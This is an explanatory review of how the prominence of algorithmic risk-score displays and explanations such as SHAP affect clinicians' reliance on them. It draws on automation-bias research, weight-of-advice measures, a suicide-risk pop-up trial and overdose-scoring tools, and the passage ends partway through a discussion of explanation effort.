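# How visual salience and explanations shape clinicians' use of algorithmic risk scores

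## What a risk score display contains and how its influence is measured

An algorithmic risk score is a number or category, computed from a patient's data, that estimates the chance of a clinical outcome such as death, an overdose, a suicide attempt or the onset of a disease. Hospitals show these scores to doctors and nurses inside the electronic health record, usually through a clinical decision support system, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. Because the clinician still makes the decision, a score helps or harms patients mainly by influencing the clinician's judgement. That influence may depend on how large and intrusive the score is and whether anything on the screen explains it.

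### From the patient record to the screen

Older decision support mostly used rules written by people, such as a warning when two drugs interact. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes the shift from these rules to machine learning, in which developers supply past patients' records and outcomes, and an algorithm finds the combination of inputs that best predicts the outcome.

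A hypothetical 74-year-old woman is admitted with pneumonia to a hospital that uses a model to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. Its developers fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest models for the purpose, to several years of admissions, using what staff knew on the first day to predict whether each patient would be alive a month later. The model starts from a constant of −3.0 and adds points for each risk factor. The woman's age adds 1.1, an oxygen saturation of 86% adds 0.9, a raised blood urea adds 0.8 and a history of heart failure adds 0.6. The total, z, is 0.4, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts to a probability of 60%. (A patient with none of the four risk factors would get about 5%.) Software recalculates the probability when a new result reaches her record and displays it on the screen. Many newer models combine their inputs in ways too complex to write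 as a short sum, but their scores are updated and displayed in the same way.

If the model is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 patients with a score of 60% die within the month, but the score doesn't identify which ones. The score can also be wrong. Challen and colleagues cite a model for acute kidney injury that raised more false alarms as the condition became rarer, and an eye-scan model that worked on images from one machine but not on those from another. A single incorrect input can cause an error too. Suppose the oxygen probe had slipped from the woman's finger and her saturation was really 96%. Without those 0.9 points, z is −0.5 and the score should be 38%, but the screen still shows 60%.

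A risk score display can have five parts: a number, a colour band, an alert, a recommendation and an explanation. A hospital can change any of them without changing the model. The colour band, often included, might turn red above 40%, which makes patients at 39% and 41% look like different kinds of case. An alert pushes the result to the clinician, and an interruptive alert stops her work until she answers or dismisses it. A recommendation proposes an action, such as "request an intensive-care review", so it depends on a judgement about what would help the patient, which a mortality model does not estimate. An explanation gives some reason why the model produced this output for the patient. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) recommends that clinical displays also show confidence intervals, the score's intended population and where the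 data came from.

Many experiments test recommendations or suggested diagnoses rather than risk scores. Their results are still relevant, but a doctor can accept that a patient has a 60% chance of dying and still reject every treatment the software proposes.

### Kinds of explanation, and two meanings of "salient"

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the score, as the points for age and oxygen do here. For more complicated models, developers often compute these shares with a method called SHAP. A saliency map, or heat map, colours the regions of an X-ray or photograph that contributed most to the model's output. An example-based explanation shows similar past patients and their outcomes. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. For example, the score would have been 38% if the oxygen saturation had been 96%. A text explanation gives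 any of these kinds of reasons in sentences.

Visual salience, or prominence, is how strongly a part of the display draws the eye through size, colour, position, motion or interruption. The term is easily confused with "saliency map", which refers to a display of information about the model. A saliency map shown as a faint heat map in the corner of a screen has little visual salience, whereas a red banner reading "60%" is highly salient but does not explain the score. A bright heat map laid over a chest X-ray both gives information about the model and draws the eye to one patch of lung. If radiologists change their diagnoses after seeing it, an experimenter cannot tell from that result alone which of the two effects was responsible.

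### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust in automation is a person's belief or attitude that an automated system will perform well. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output, whatever the person says about trust. Psychologists had long studied trust between people before anyone applied the idea to machines. According to Wong and colleagues, Bainbridge's essay *Ironies of Automation* laid the groundwork by arguing that operators must be able to understand an automated system to work with it, and Muir published the first study explicitly about trust in automation in 1987. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* treats a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley as the foundation of the subject. That paper separated the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it too much), its disuse (relying on it too little) and its abuse.

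Medicine already had examples of both too much and too little trust in automation. People died after operators relied too heavily on the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, while clinicians override many medication warnings because they have seen too many irrelevant ones. Lee and See's 2004 review of the research defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Because trust can be too high or too low, they wanted it to match what the system can do.

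People may rely on a system more or less than their trust in it would suggest. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A junior doctor alone on a night shift may be in that position. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance from decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice at r = .425. Trust scores therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in behaviour, and an experiment that reports only those scores does not show how much people relied on the advice.

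The idea of automation bias came from aviation research and reached clinical decision support later. In the standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, the harm begins before the decision, when the doctor stops looking for information. Skitka and colleagues, cited in *Black Box Warning*, made the same point about aviation, arguing that automated cues make people less likely to seek other diagnostic information or to work through all the information they have. Challen and colleagues add the related concept of automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

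Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A clinician makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong output, as the doctor would if she moved the woman with pneumonia to intensive care because a slipped probe had produced a wrong score. In an error of omission, she misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, the doctor might miss early sepsis in the man in the next bed because his blood results have not arrived, so his score is only 6% and no alert appears.

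Dratsch and colleagues measured commission in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. All the suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which built the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

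Measuring errors of omission needs a different design, because the experimenter has to withhold a warning and compare the result with having no system at all. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, used this design and found that correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. When the software failed to raise a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who prescribed without any support. A display that stays blank below some threshold gives no explanation for the blank, so explaining the scores that do appear can help only against errors of commission.

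### Weight of advice

The commonest way to measure how far a score moves a clinician is to ask for her estimate twice, before and after she sees it. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor first puts the woman's risk of death at 20%, then sees the score of 60% and revises her estimate to 32%. The weight is (32 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 12 / 40 = 0.3. It would be 0 if the doctor ignored the score and 1 if she adopted it outright.

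The measure has no value when the first estimate already equals the advice, so researchers drop those cases. People overshoot the advice in about 6% of cases, according to the literature that *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites, and researchers usually set the weight in those cases to 1. Like many others, the same paper uses absolute values in both the numerator and the denominator, so a doctor who moved away from the score, down to 8%, would also get 0.3. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, kept the sign, and would give her −0.3. Early research on advice, which *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reviews, found that people give less weight to advice the further it lies from their own view, so average weights from two experiments are hard to compare unless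 the participants saw similar cases.

Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, applied the measure to a real prognostic score. They asked 283 palliative care clinicians to estimate two-week survival for five patients with advanced cancer, then showed them a second estimate and let them revise. The researchers correctly told half the clinicians that the second estimate came from an algorithm, and that the tool was about as accurate as a doctor or nurse. The others believed that it came from a colleague of another profession. Clinicians gave the second estimate an average weight of 0.44 when it was attributed to the algorithm and 0.31 when it was attributed to a colleague. Both groups saw identical figures, so the difference came from the label rather than the quality of the advice.

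The measure shows only how far a judgement moved, not whether it should have moved. If the woman's oxygen reading is sound and 60% is the best available estimate, a weight of 0.3 leaves the doctor 28 points too low, and she should have adopted the score in full. If the probe had slipped, the better estimate is 38%. The doctor's 32% is then only 6 points too low, while a weight of 1 would have put her 22 points too high. A weight of 0.45 would have given exactly 38%. A display that raises the average weight therefore improves judgement when the score is right and worsens it when the score is badly wrong.

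### Appropriate reliance in 100 cases

Researchers therefore try to measure appropriate reliance. On the common definition, a person relies on a system appropriately if she agrees with it when it is correct and disagrees when it is incorrect. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this definition but notes that the literature has never settled on one. Applying it to a risk score requires deciding what "correct" means for a probability. One way is to classify the score as high or low risk and compare that category with what happened.

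Suppose a model sorts 100 patients into high and low risk, and is right about 80 and wrong about 20. Clinicians judge all 100 with the help of one display or another.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores followed (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 64 (80%) |
| Wrong scores rejected (of 20) | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |

Overall accuracy is 80% with both displays, the same as the model alone. Clinicians using display A almost always follow the score, while those using display B catch 16 wrong scores but also reject 16 right ones. This difference would affect accuracy if the hospital's patients changed and the model were right in only 60 cases of 100. At the same two rates, clinicians using display A would make 65 correct decisions (57 + 8), and those using display B would still make 80 (48 + 32). The two rates also don't account for the unequal harm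 done by a missed death and a false alarm.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

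A further difficulty is that a clinician who "follows" a right score may simply have known the answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023 that looks only at cases in which the person and the system start out differently and one of them is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the two formulas:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

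relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Data from Küper and colleagues show how much this changes the result. They had 223 dermatologists classify 24 skin lesions each as benign or malignant, before and after seeing advice that was wrong for five of the 24. Using simple rates like those in the table above, the dermatologists' final answer was right in 70% of cases where the advice was right (2,986 of 4,237) and 44% of cases where it was wrong (490 of 1,115). The 70% overstates their reliance on the advice, because in 2,847 of those 2,986 cases the dermatologist had been right from the start. The dermatologists mostly kept to their own opinion. Where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, they switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%. Their relative self-reliance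 was 86%.

Part of that stubbornness may come from how the answers were scored. The dermatologists answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as correct only if it fell clearly on the correct side. A doctor who moved towards good advice without crossing the line was therefore counted as having ignored it. Similarly, the doctor who went from 20% to 32% has a weight of advice of 0.3, but with a cut-off at 50% her reliance would be recorded as zero.

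One of the two relative rates can also improve while the other worsens, which a single average would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples accepted correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations, but they also gave up their own correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation. Evidence from clinicians is also scarcer than the volume of research suggests. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices.

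Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the common definition because it judges a decision by whether the advice turned out to be correct, which the clinician could not have known. If a doctor dismisses a sound score showing a 60% risk of death, the decision will seem to have been right in the 40 of every 100 such cases where the patient survives. They instead define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is whatever a perfectly rational decision-maker would reach with the same information. They divide any shortfall from this ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, even at the ideal rate.

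Making a risk score larger could plausibly change how often clinicians follow it, but it gives them no new way to judge when they should. An explanation is supposed to help them make that judgment.

### Three views and four questions

Whether explanations do so is disputed, and there are three competing views. The first is that prominence determines use, because clinicians act on what they notice and a reason in small print changes little. The second is that explanations let clinicians check a score. For example, a list of contributions might lead the doctor to look at the oxygen probe. The third is that a stated reason makes any score more convincing, whether or not the score is right. The disagreement comes down to four questions. The first is whether explanations help clinicians reject a wrong score. They should if they make checking possible, they should do the reverse if they persuade,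 and they should make little difference if prominence determines use. The second is whether a prominent score influences clinicians more than an explanation on the same screen. The third is whether clinicians rely on scores because they trust them, as one would expect if explanations persuade, or whether attention and habit lead them to follow scores they would not say they trust. The fourth is whether a changed risk estimate changes treatment. If the doctor moves from 20% to 32% but orders what she would have ordered anyway, the display has made no difference to the woman with pneumonia.

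## The view that prominence determines whether a score is used

The first view starts from the fact that a score cannot change anyone's judgement if nobody notices it, and from the way hospital staff read records. The doctor looking after the woman with pneumonia may have the chart open for two minutes between other patients and will look at only part of it. If the 60% is in small grey type at the edge of the screen, the doctor may never read it, and then will not read the list of contributing factors beneath it either. People who take this view would therefore improve where and how the score appears before working on an explanation.

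### How people divide their attention

Aviation researchers have a model of how people choose where to look on a crowded display. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies pilots, is one of its main developers. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into software that simulates pilots at work. Their formula for the chance that a person looks next at a given area is:

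P(area) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters stand for properties of the area, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person's attention. Salience (S) is how strongly an event there catches the eye. In the pilot software, an analyst rates it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head, which the software calculates as the angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90 degrees. Expectancy (EX) reflects how often the information changes, since people look more often where things happen. Value (V) is how much the information matters to the person's current tasks. For a pilot mainly trying to avoid a collision, Gore and colleagues give the front window a value of 0.5 and the main flight display 0.08.

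Suppose that all four weights are 1 and the doctor has the pneumonia patient's record open. The risk score lies 18 degrees from her gaze (effort 0.2), rarely changes (expectancy 0.333) and has a value of 0.3. Effort is subtracted, so the total is 0.43. The blood results lie 9 degrees away (effort 0.1), change often (expectancy 1) and have a value of 0.6, for a total of 1.5, so she looks at them. If the score turns red and brightens, its salience of 2 raises its total to 2.43 and she looks there first. With these weights, the totals only rank the areas and are not probabilities. This result comes partly from the scale, because Gore and colleagues capped the other three terms at 1 and let salience go higher.

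The SEEV model predicts pilots' gaze well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared its predictions with pilots' scanning of a realistic 747 cockpit and found a correlation of 0.85. In a simpler simulation, an extended version predicted how quickly and accurately pilots noticed changes in the flight-mode indicators, with correlations above 0.95 across conditions. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested the model against 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events. They point out that many accidents happened partly because the crew failed to notice something inconspicuous outside the centre of vision. The model also has some support from hospitals. In *Differences in attentional strategies by novice and experienced operating theatre scrub nurses*, the gaze of 20 nurses during caesarean sections correlated with the optimal pattern under SEEV.

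But pilots and theatre nurses monitor a scene continuously, whereas a doctor opens a record, looks for a few items and closes it. Two of SEEV's four terms, expectancy and value, also depend on what the person has learned and is trying to do. A doctor who has found the score irrelevant in the past will value it less and look at it less often, wherever the hospital puts it. SEEV therefore supports the claim that salience matters, but it doesn't imply that salience alone determines whether a doctor uses a score.

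### From noticing a score to relying on it

The model also covers only where the doctor looks, so a supporter of this view still needs a reason why a score that catches her attention should shape her decision. Parasuraman and Manzey offered one in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments. Earlier researchers had mostly treated automation complacency and automation bias as separate problems, but they proposed a single model of both, centered on attention. They argued that a heavy workload leads to complacency because manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention.

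That describes a hospital ward fairly well. A red 60% gives the doctor an immediate answer. To check it, she would have to read the notes, look at the trend in oxygen saturation and perhaps walk to the bedside to see whether the probe has slipped, all of which takes attention away from her other patients. So she may stop looking once she has the number, even if she doesn't trust it much. She would be just as likely to stop if the correct figure were 38%. If this account is right, doctors will use a score more when the hospital makes it more prominent, including when the score is wrong.

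### The Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial

The best clinical evidence for the view comes from a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two displays of the same risk score in three neurology clinics. Some neurological patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, have a raised risk of suicide, but the clinics did not screen every patient for it.

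The model estimates a patient's chance of attempting suicide in the next 30 days from diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics. It ran whenever a patient checked in, and a score of 2% or more triggered a display. Scores reached that threshold at 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) between August 2022 and February 2023. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in an earlier test in which clinicians saw no alerts, one in 23 flagged patients later reported suicidal thoughts.

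Software in the electronic record randomly assigned each of the 596 visits to one of the two displays. In the first, a window opened over the clinician's work and an icon appeared in the panel that summarises the patient. In the second, only the panel changed, to show the words "elevated suicide risk score". A clinician who hovered over those words got the same window, with the same options. Both groups could therefore read the same information, so the result cannot be due to one display having an explanation that the other lacked.

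Clinicians decided to screen the patient at 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and at 12 of 307 visits with the passive display (4%), so the rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up. The researchers had expected 20% and 5%. The 18-fold difference they report is the odds ratio (17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8).

A decision to screen was only a choice the clinician entered in the alert, so two team members also read the notes from every visit. They found documented assessments at 63 visits with the pop-up (22%) and 11 with the passive display (4%). The pop-up rate was still about six times as high, but the gap was much smaller than for decisions to screen. Clinicians documented an assessment after 11 of 12 decisions to screen in the passive group, but after only 63 of 121 in the pop-up group. In the other 58 cases, some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing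 it down, and some may have meant to ask but run out of time.

A year earlier, with neither display in place, staff in the same clinics had documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar scores (64 of 832). That is twice the rate in the passive group, but a discreet notice probably didn't make neurologists less likely to ask about suicide. The difference may be due to how assessments were counted. All the documented assessments in both groups (63 and 11) followed a decision that the clinician had entered in the alert, so the figures seem to leave out clinicians who asked without entering one. If so, 4% understates how often clinicians in the passive group assessed their patients.

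No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt, episode of suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admission in the following 30 days. The trial was too small to detect a difference in attempts between the groups. However, the scores averaged 3.4% in one group and 3.3% in the other, which implies about 19 attempts in a month among the 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded because patients received care elsewhere or none at all, but the model likely overstated the risk in these clinics. Clinicians who got the pop-up still acted on it in four cases out of ten. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a test of another suicide-risk model in three large health systems, with suicide attempts as the main outcome.

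### What the pop-up changed besides visibility

The Vanderbilt result shows that presentation can matter a great deal even when the content stays the same. It is weaker evidence about visual salience, because the two displays differed in several ways. The pop-up was more salient because it was larger and appeared suddenly in the middle of the clinician's work. It also saved her from having to hover over the panel, and it blocked her work until she responded. SEEV has no term for that last feature, because it concerns what a person must do after looking.

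A neurologist could read "elevated suicide risk score" in the panel, decide to raise the subject at the end of the appointment and then forget. The window required her to decide immediately. At 295 visits in the passive group, no clinician recorded a decision to screen, and the trial has no eye-tracking data to show which clinicians never saw the words and which saw them and moved on. Because the display was randomly assigned by visit, the same clinician could see both versions, and one who had come to expect a window for high-risk patients might have taken its absence as reassurance.

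Researchers could separate the effect of visibility from that of the forced response by testing a third display, such as a large red banner that requires no response. If clinicians acted on the banner almost as often as on the pop-up, visibility would be the main cause. If they acted on it hardly more often than on the small text, the forced response would be the main cause. Walsh and colleagues cite earlier studies of heart failure drugs, isolation of infectious patients and depression questionnaires in which interruptive alerts also changed behaviour more than passive ones. Those studies strengthen the case for interruption, but they don't separate the two effects either.

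### An overdose flag with and without prompts

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, 2026) describes the design of a primary care trial that has the untreated comparison group the Vanderbilt trial lacked. Each week, a model at UPMC, a health system centred on Pennsylvania, estimates each eligible patient's risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. The researchers randomised 181 practices to three conditions.

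Clinicians in the usual-care practices see nothing new. Those in the flag-only practices see a passive notice of elevated risk in the summary panel, the same part of the record that the Vanderbilt team used. Those in the remaining practices see the flag and also get prompts as they prescribe. One prompt offers a preselected order for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. They are also prompted to write a brief reason when they start a patient on an opioid, exceed a daily dose equivalent to 50 mg of morphine, or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. After four months, each patient gets one point for having a naloxone prescription, one for a lower opioid dose, and one for not having an opioid and a benzodiazepine prescribed together.

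The team enrolled the 798 patients for the main analysis between March and May 2025, and Gellad expects results by mid-2027. To set the sample size, the researchers assumed that 12% of patients would have naloxone under usual care, 17.3% with the flag alone and 20.7% with the flag and prompts. They therefore assumed the passive flag would produce about 60% of the improvement, but the Vanderbilt result gives little reason to expect that much from it.

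Even a clear success for the prompts would not show that visibility alone made the difference, because they also add a default order and a request for reasons. Comparing the flag alone with usual care comes closer to testing the prominence view, but it shows only whether an unobtrusive notice has any effect. The researchers will formally test this comparison only if the flag with prompts first proves better than usual care.

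### NarxCare, a prominent score with little explanation

NarxCare, a commercial overdose risk tool from Bamboo Health, is already in wide use. It calculates its scores from the databases in which American states record prescriptions of controlled drugs. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 states have integrated it into those databases. Each patient gets separate scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and an overall score for the risk of a fatal overdose. Some electronic records show these scores beside the patient's height, weight and allergies, where clinicians routinely look and can easily mistake a prediction for a measurement.

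They can find out much less about how the software calculates the number. In September 2023 Bamboo Health published a technical description of the overdose model, which is a logistic regression like the one in the pneumonia example. Its inputs include how many prescribers and pharmacies a patient has used and how large the opioid doses were, but other elements remain secret. Clinicians who treat pain and addiction have warned that such inputs can mislead, because a cancer patient with several specialists may look like someone collecting opioids from several doctors.

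Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the model from the published description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. They judged the results mainly by precision, the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the predicted outcome. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 0.75. The rebuilt models had a precision between 0.01 and 0.32, even after the researchers added information about patients' neighbourhoods and tried more complex methods.

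These figures do not show that NarxCare is this inaccurate, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that they do. Bamboo Health trained its model on overdose deaths in a Midwestern state. The California database doesn't record overdoses, so the rebuilt version had to predict which patients would receive medication for opioid addiction, while the version for the insurance data predicted diagnosed opioid-related harms. Precision also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. A model that flags 57% of true cases and 19% of everyone else would have a precision of 75% in a sample where half the people are cases, but only 3% where one person in 100 is, about the proportion in the California data. Still, outsiders cannot confirm the 0.75 from the published information, so clinicians who see the score have to rely largely on the company's own claims about its accuracy.

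Wang and colleagues refer to mounting reports of patients who couldn't get pain treatment because of their scores, although Bamboo Health tells clinicians not to base decisions on the scores alone. If those reports are typical, a prominent number can change treatment with very little explanation. But they are individual accounts, with no comparison group of clinicians who saw the same scores displayed less prominently. Prescribers also have other reasons to pay attention to the scores. Some fear investigation by drug enforcement agencies, and one physician in Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool*, said that the law requires a check of the prescription database every time. In SEEV's terms, a score from that database has a high value to a prescriber even when it isn't displayed prominently.

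### Alert fatigue

If prominence gets scores used, hospitals will be tempted to make every score prominent. The usual objection is that this would cause alert fatigue, and clinicians would start dismissing scores without reading them, much as they already override many medication warnings. They may still notice a new alert, but they would have learned from earlier ones that it probably doesn't matter.

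Nguyen and colleagues faced both sides of this problem when they designed an overdose alert at University of Florida Health with the help of 13 primary care physicians. One early idea was a passive flag in the summary panel. The physicians objected that passive alerts clutter the screen and lose their effect over time, so the team chose a pop-up that appears when a doctor signs an opioid prescription. But the physicians also complained about the number of alerts they already had. One who overrode many unimportant alerts said, "I worry that I override something important." In response, the team extended the minimum time before the new alert could reappear from six months to 12, and had it replace an existing opioid warning whenever both applied.

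Another physician would not act on passive alerts because the process was too involved, a problem that making the alerts more noticeable would not fix. This doctor had recently spent an hour and a half on the paperwork for one patient's opioid prescription.

The Florida team also found that it matters which part of a display stands out. An early version marked high risk with a red pointer, and some physicians said they would refer a patient labeled high risk straight to an addiction or pain specialist. The designers had wanted careful follow-up in primary care, so they changed "high risk" to "elevated risk", stated the risk as 1 in 125 and made the recommended actions more conspicuous than the risk itself. The evidence comes from interviews and prototype trials with 13 doctors, so it shows what they thought they would do rather than what they did with patients.

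The Vanderbilt trial had too few pop-ups to show how quickly fatigue would set in. Its 71 clinicians received 289 over six months, or about four each. Even at that rate, they did not decide to screen at 168 of the 289 visits (58%). A hospital that used the same kind of window for sepsis, falls, kidney injury and readmission would interrupt its staff far more often, and each window would probably get less attention. A selective model limits the interruptions, since the Vanderbilt pop-up appeared at fewer than 4% of all visits, but each score the hospital adds still increases the total. In research that Walsh and colleagues cite, clinicians preferred passive displays but acknowledged that they might not see them or use them as often.

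## The view that explanations let clinicians check a score

A clinician who notices a score still has to decide whether to believe it. People who hold this view think an explanation helps her decide by showing which facts most affected the score. She can then compare those facts with what she knows about the patient and discard a score that is based on an error or an irrelevant fact.

In the case of the slipped probe, a list of contributions would show the doctor that a low oxygen saturation had raised the pneumonia patient's score. The patient is chatting comfortably and her lips are pink, which doesn't fit a reading of 86%, so the doctor checks the probe. The 60% score alone would have given the doctor no particular reason to check it.

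The list could also draw the doctor's attention to a fact that is true but not very relevant. If the woman has had kidney disease for years, her urea is always high, so it is weak evidence of how severe her pneumonia is. The doctor would then have a reason to think 60% is too high, although she would have to judge by how much. A full list of inputs would also let her see what the model had left out, such as a cancer diagnosed last week.

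### Support in medicine and in law

*Artificial intelligence in respiratory medicine*, a 2026 review, calls for every AI system in the field to come with SHAP or LIME, two methods for explaining a model's output. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour for cases similar to a single patient's. With these explanations, lung specialists could see which features had raised an alarm, and according to the review, this would turn AI into a "verifiable diagnostic partner".

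European data protection law offers a different justification for explanations, based on patients' rights. Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, refer to patients' right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when machine learning influences decisions about their care. They argue that doctors will probably have to understand and trust a model's output and then explain it. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* goes further, interpreting the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as effectively requiring an explanation of any prediction based on a person's data. The difference matters for checking a score, because a general account of how the model works might count as information about its logic, but a doctor would need the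 individual patient's inputs to find a slipped probe.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, quotes writers who think clinicians don't need a detailed account of each output if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. This is a good reply to people who want explanations mainly as a source of trust, but a weaker one to people who want them for checking scores, because a model that is accurate across a million patients can still be wrong about one of them if it is given a bad reading.

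### What a Shapley value measures

The pneumonia model is easy to explain because its points add up. In more complex models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there is no single obvious way to divide credit for the score among them. SHAP divides it using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together.

A model with two features, A and B, might predict a risk of 10% for a patient with neither, 18% with A alone, 14% with B alone and 30% with both. Together the features add 20 percentage points. A alone adds 8 and B alone adds 4, so the other 8 appear only when both are present. The Shapley method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each one's contribution.

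| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 18 − 10 = 8 | 30 − 18 = 12 |
| B first, then A | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 12 | 8 |

So A gets 12 points and B gets 8, which add up to the 20. For M features, the general formula for the share of feature i is:

share of i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here S ranges over every set of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f is the model's prediction when the features in S have the patient's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two features.

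These shares describe the model's arithmetic and do not show that A causes the illness. If A were "arrived by ambulance", the model might add 12 points because sicker people call ambulances, but sending the next patient by taxi would not lower her risk. The shares do not show whether the model is right either, because they always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, even in a badly built model. They also depend on the baseline that the designers chose.

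A doctor who uses the shares to check a score can also get the wrong number. Suppose she discovers that A was a recording error. She might subtract its 12 points and settle on 18%, but the model predicts 14% for a patient with B alone. The correct amount to subtract is 16 points, the drop in the prediction when only A returns to its baseline value.

A simpler method called Occlusion-1 calculates exactly that drop. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared it with SHAP on QCancer, a British calculator of cancer risk. One of their invented patients, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing, has a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. Occlusion-1 attributes 30.8 points of this to difficulty swallowing. If her doctor had misheard her and she could swallow normally, the estimate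 would be about 1.1%, well below the 3% at which British guidelines advise referral, so it would clearly be worth asking her about swallowing again. But Occlusion-1 also has a drawback, because its shares don't add up to the total risk. The six on this patient's list come to 108 points, although her risk is 31.9%.

Rago and colleagues showed such explanations to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, and asked them to pick the correct description of the percentages from four options. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The students chose correctly an estimated 24% of the time for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1. The estimated rates for the public were 32% and 24%, neither reliably better than chance. Most people could still read the ranking of features. Among the students, 86% correctly named the most important feature in at least three of the four explanations they saw.

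That may be enough to find the slipped probe, since the doctor only has to see oxygen saturation near the top of the list. But she needs to understand the numbers to decide how much to discount the score.

The format of the explanation also affected how well people felt they understood it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding of SHAP charts at 5.6 and of Occlusion-1 explanations written in sentences at 6.6. The students' ratings were 6.2 and 6.7. When both methods were shown as charts, neither group's ratings differed clearly between them, so the higher ratings for Occlusion-1 may have come from the sentences rather than from the simpler method.

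### When checking is worth the effort

Even a clinician who understands an explanation may not use it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice between doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer, and accepting it. The options differ in how much time and mental effort they take and how likely they are to lead to the right answer, and people tend to choose the one that seems to offer the best balance. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

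Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as making the original estimate, so participants had little reason to check it.

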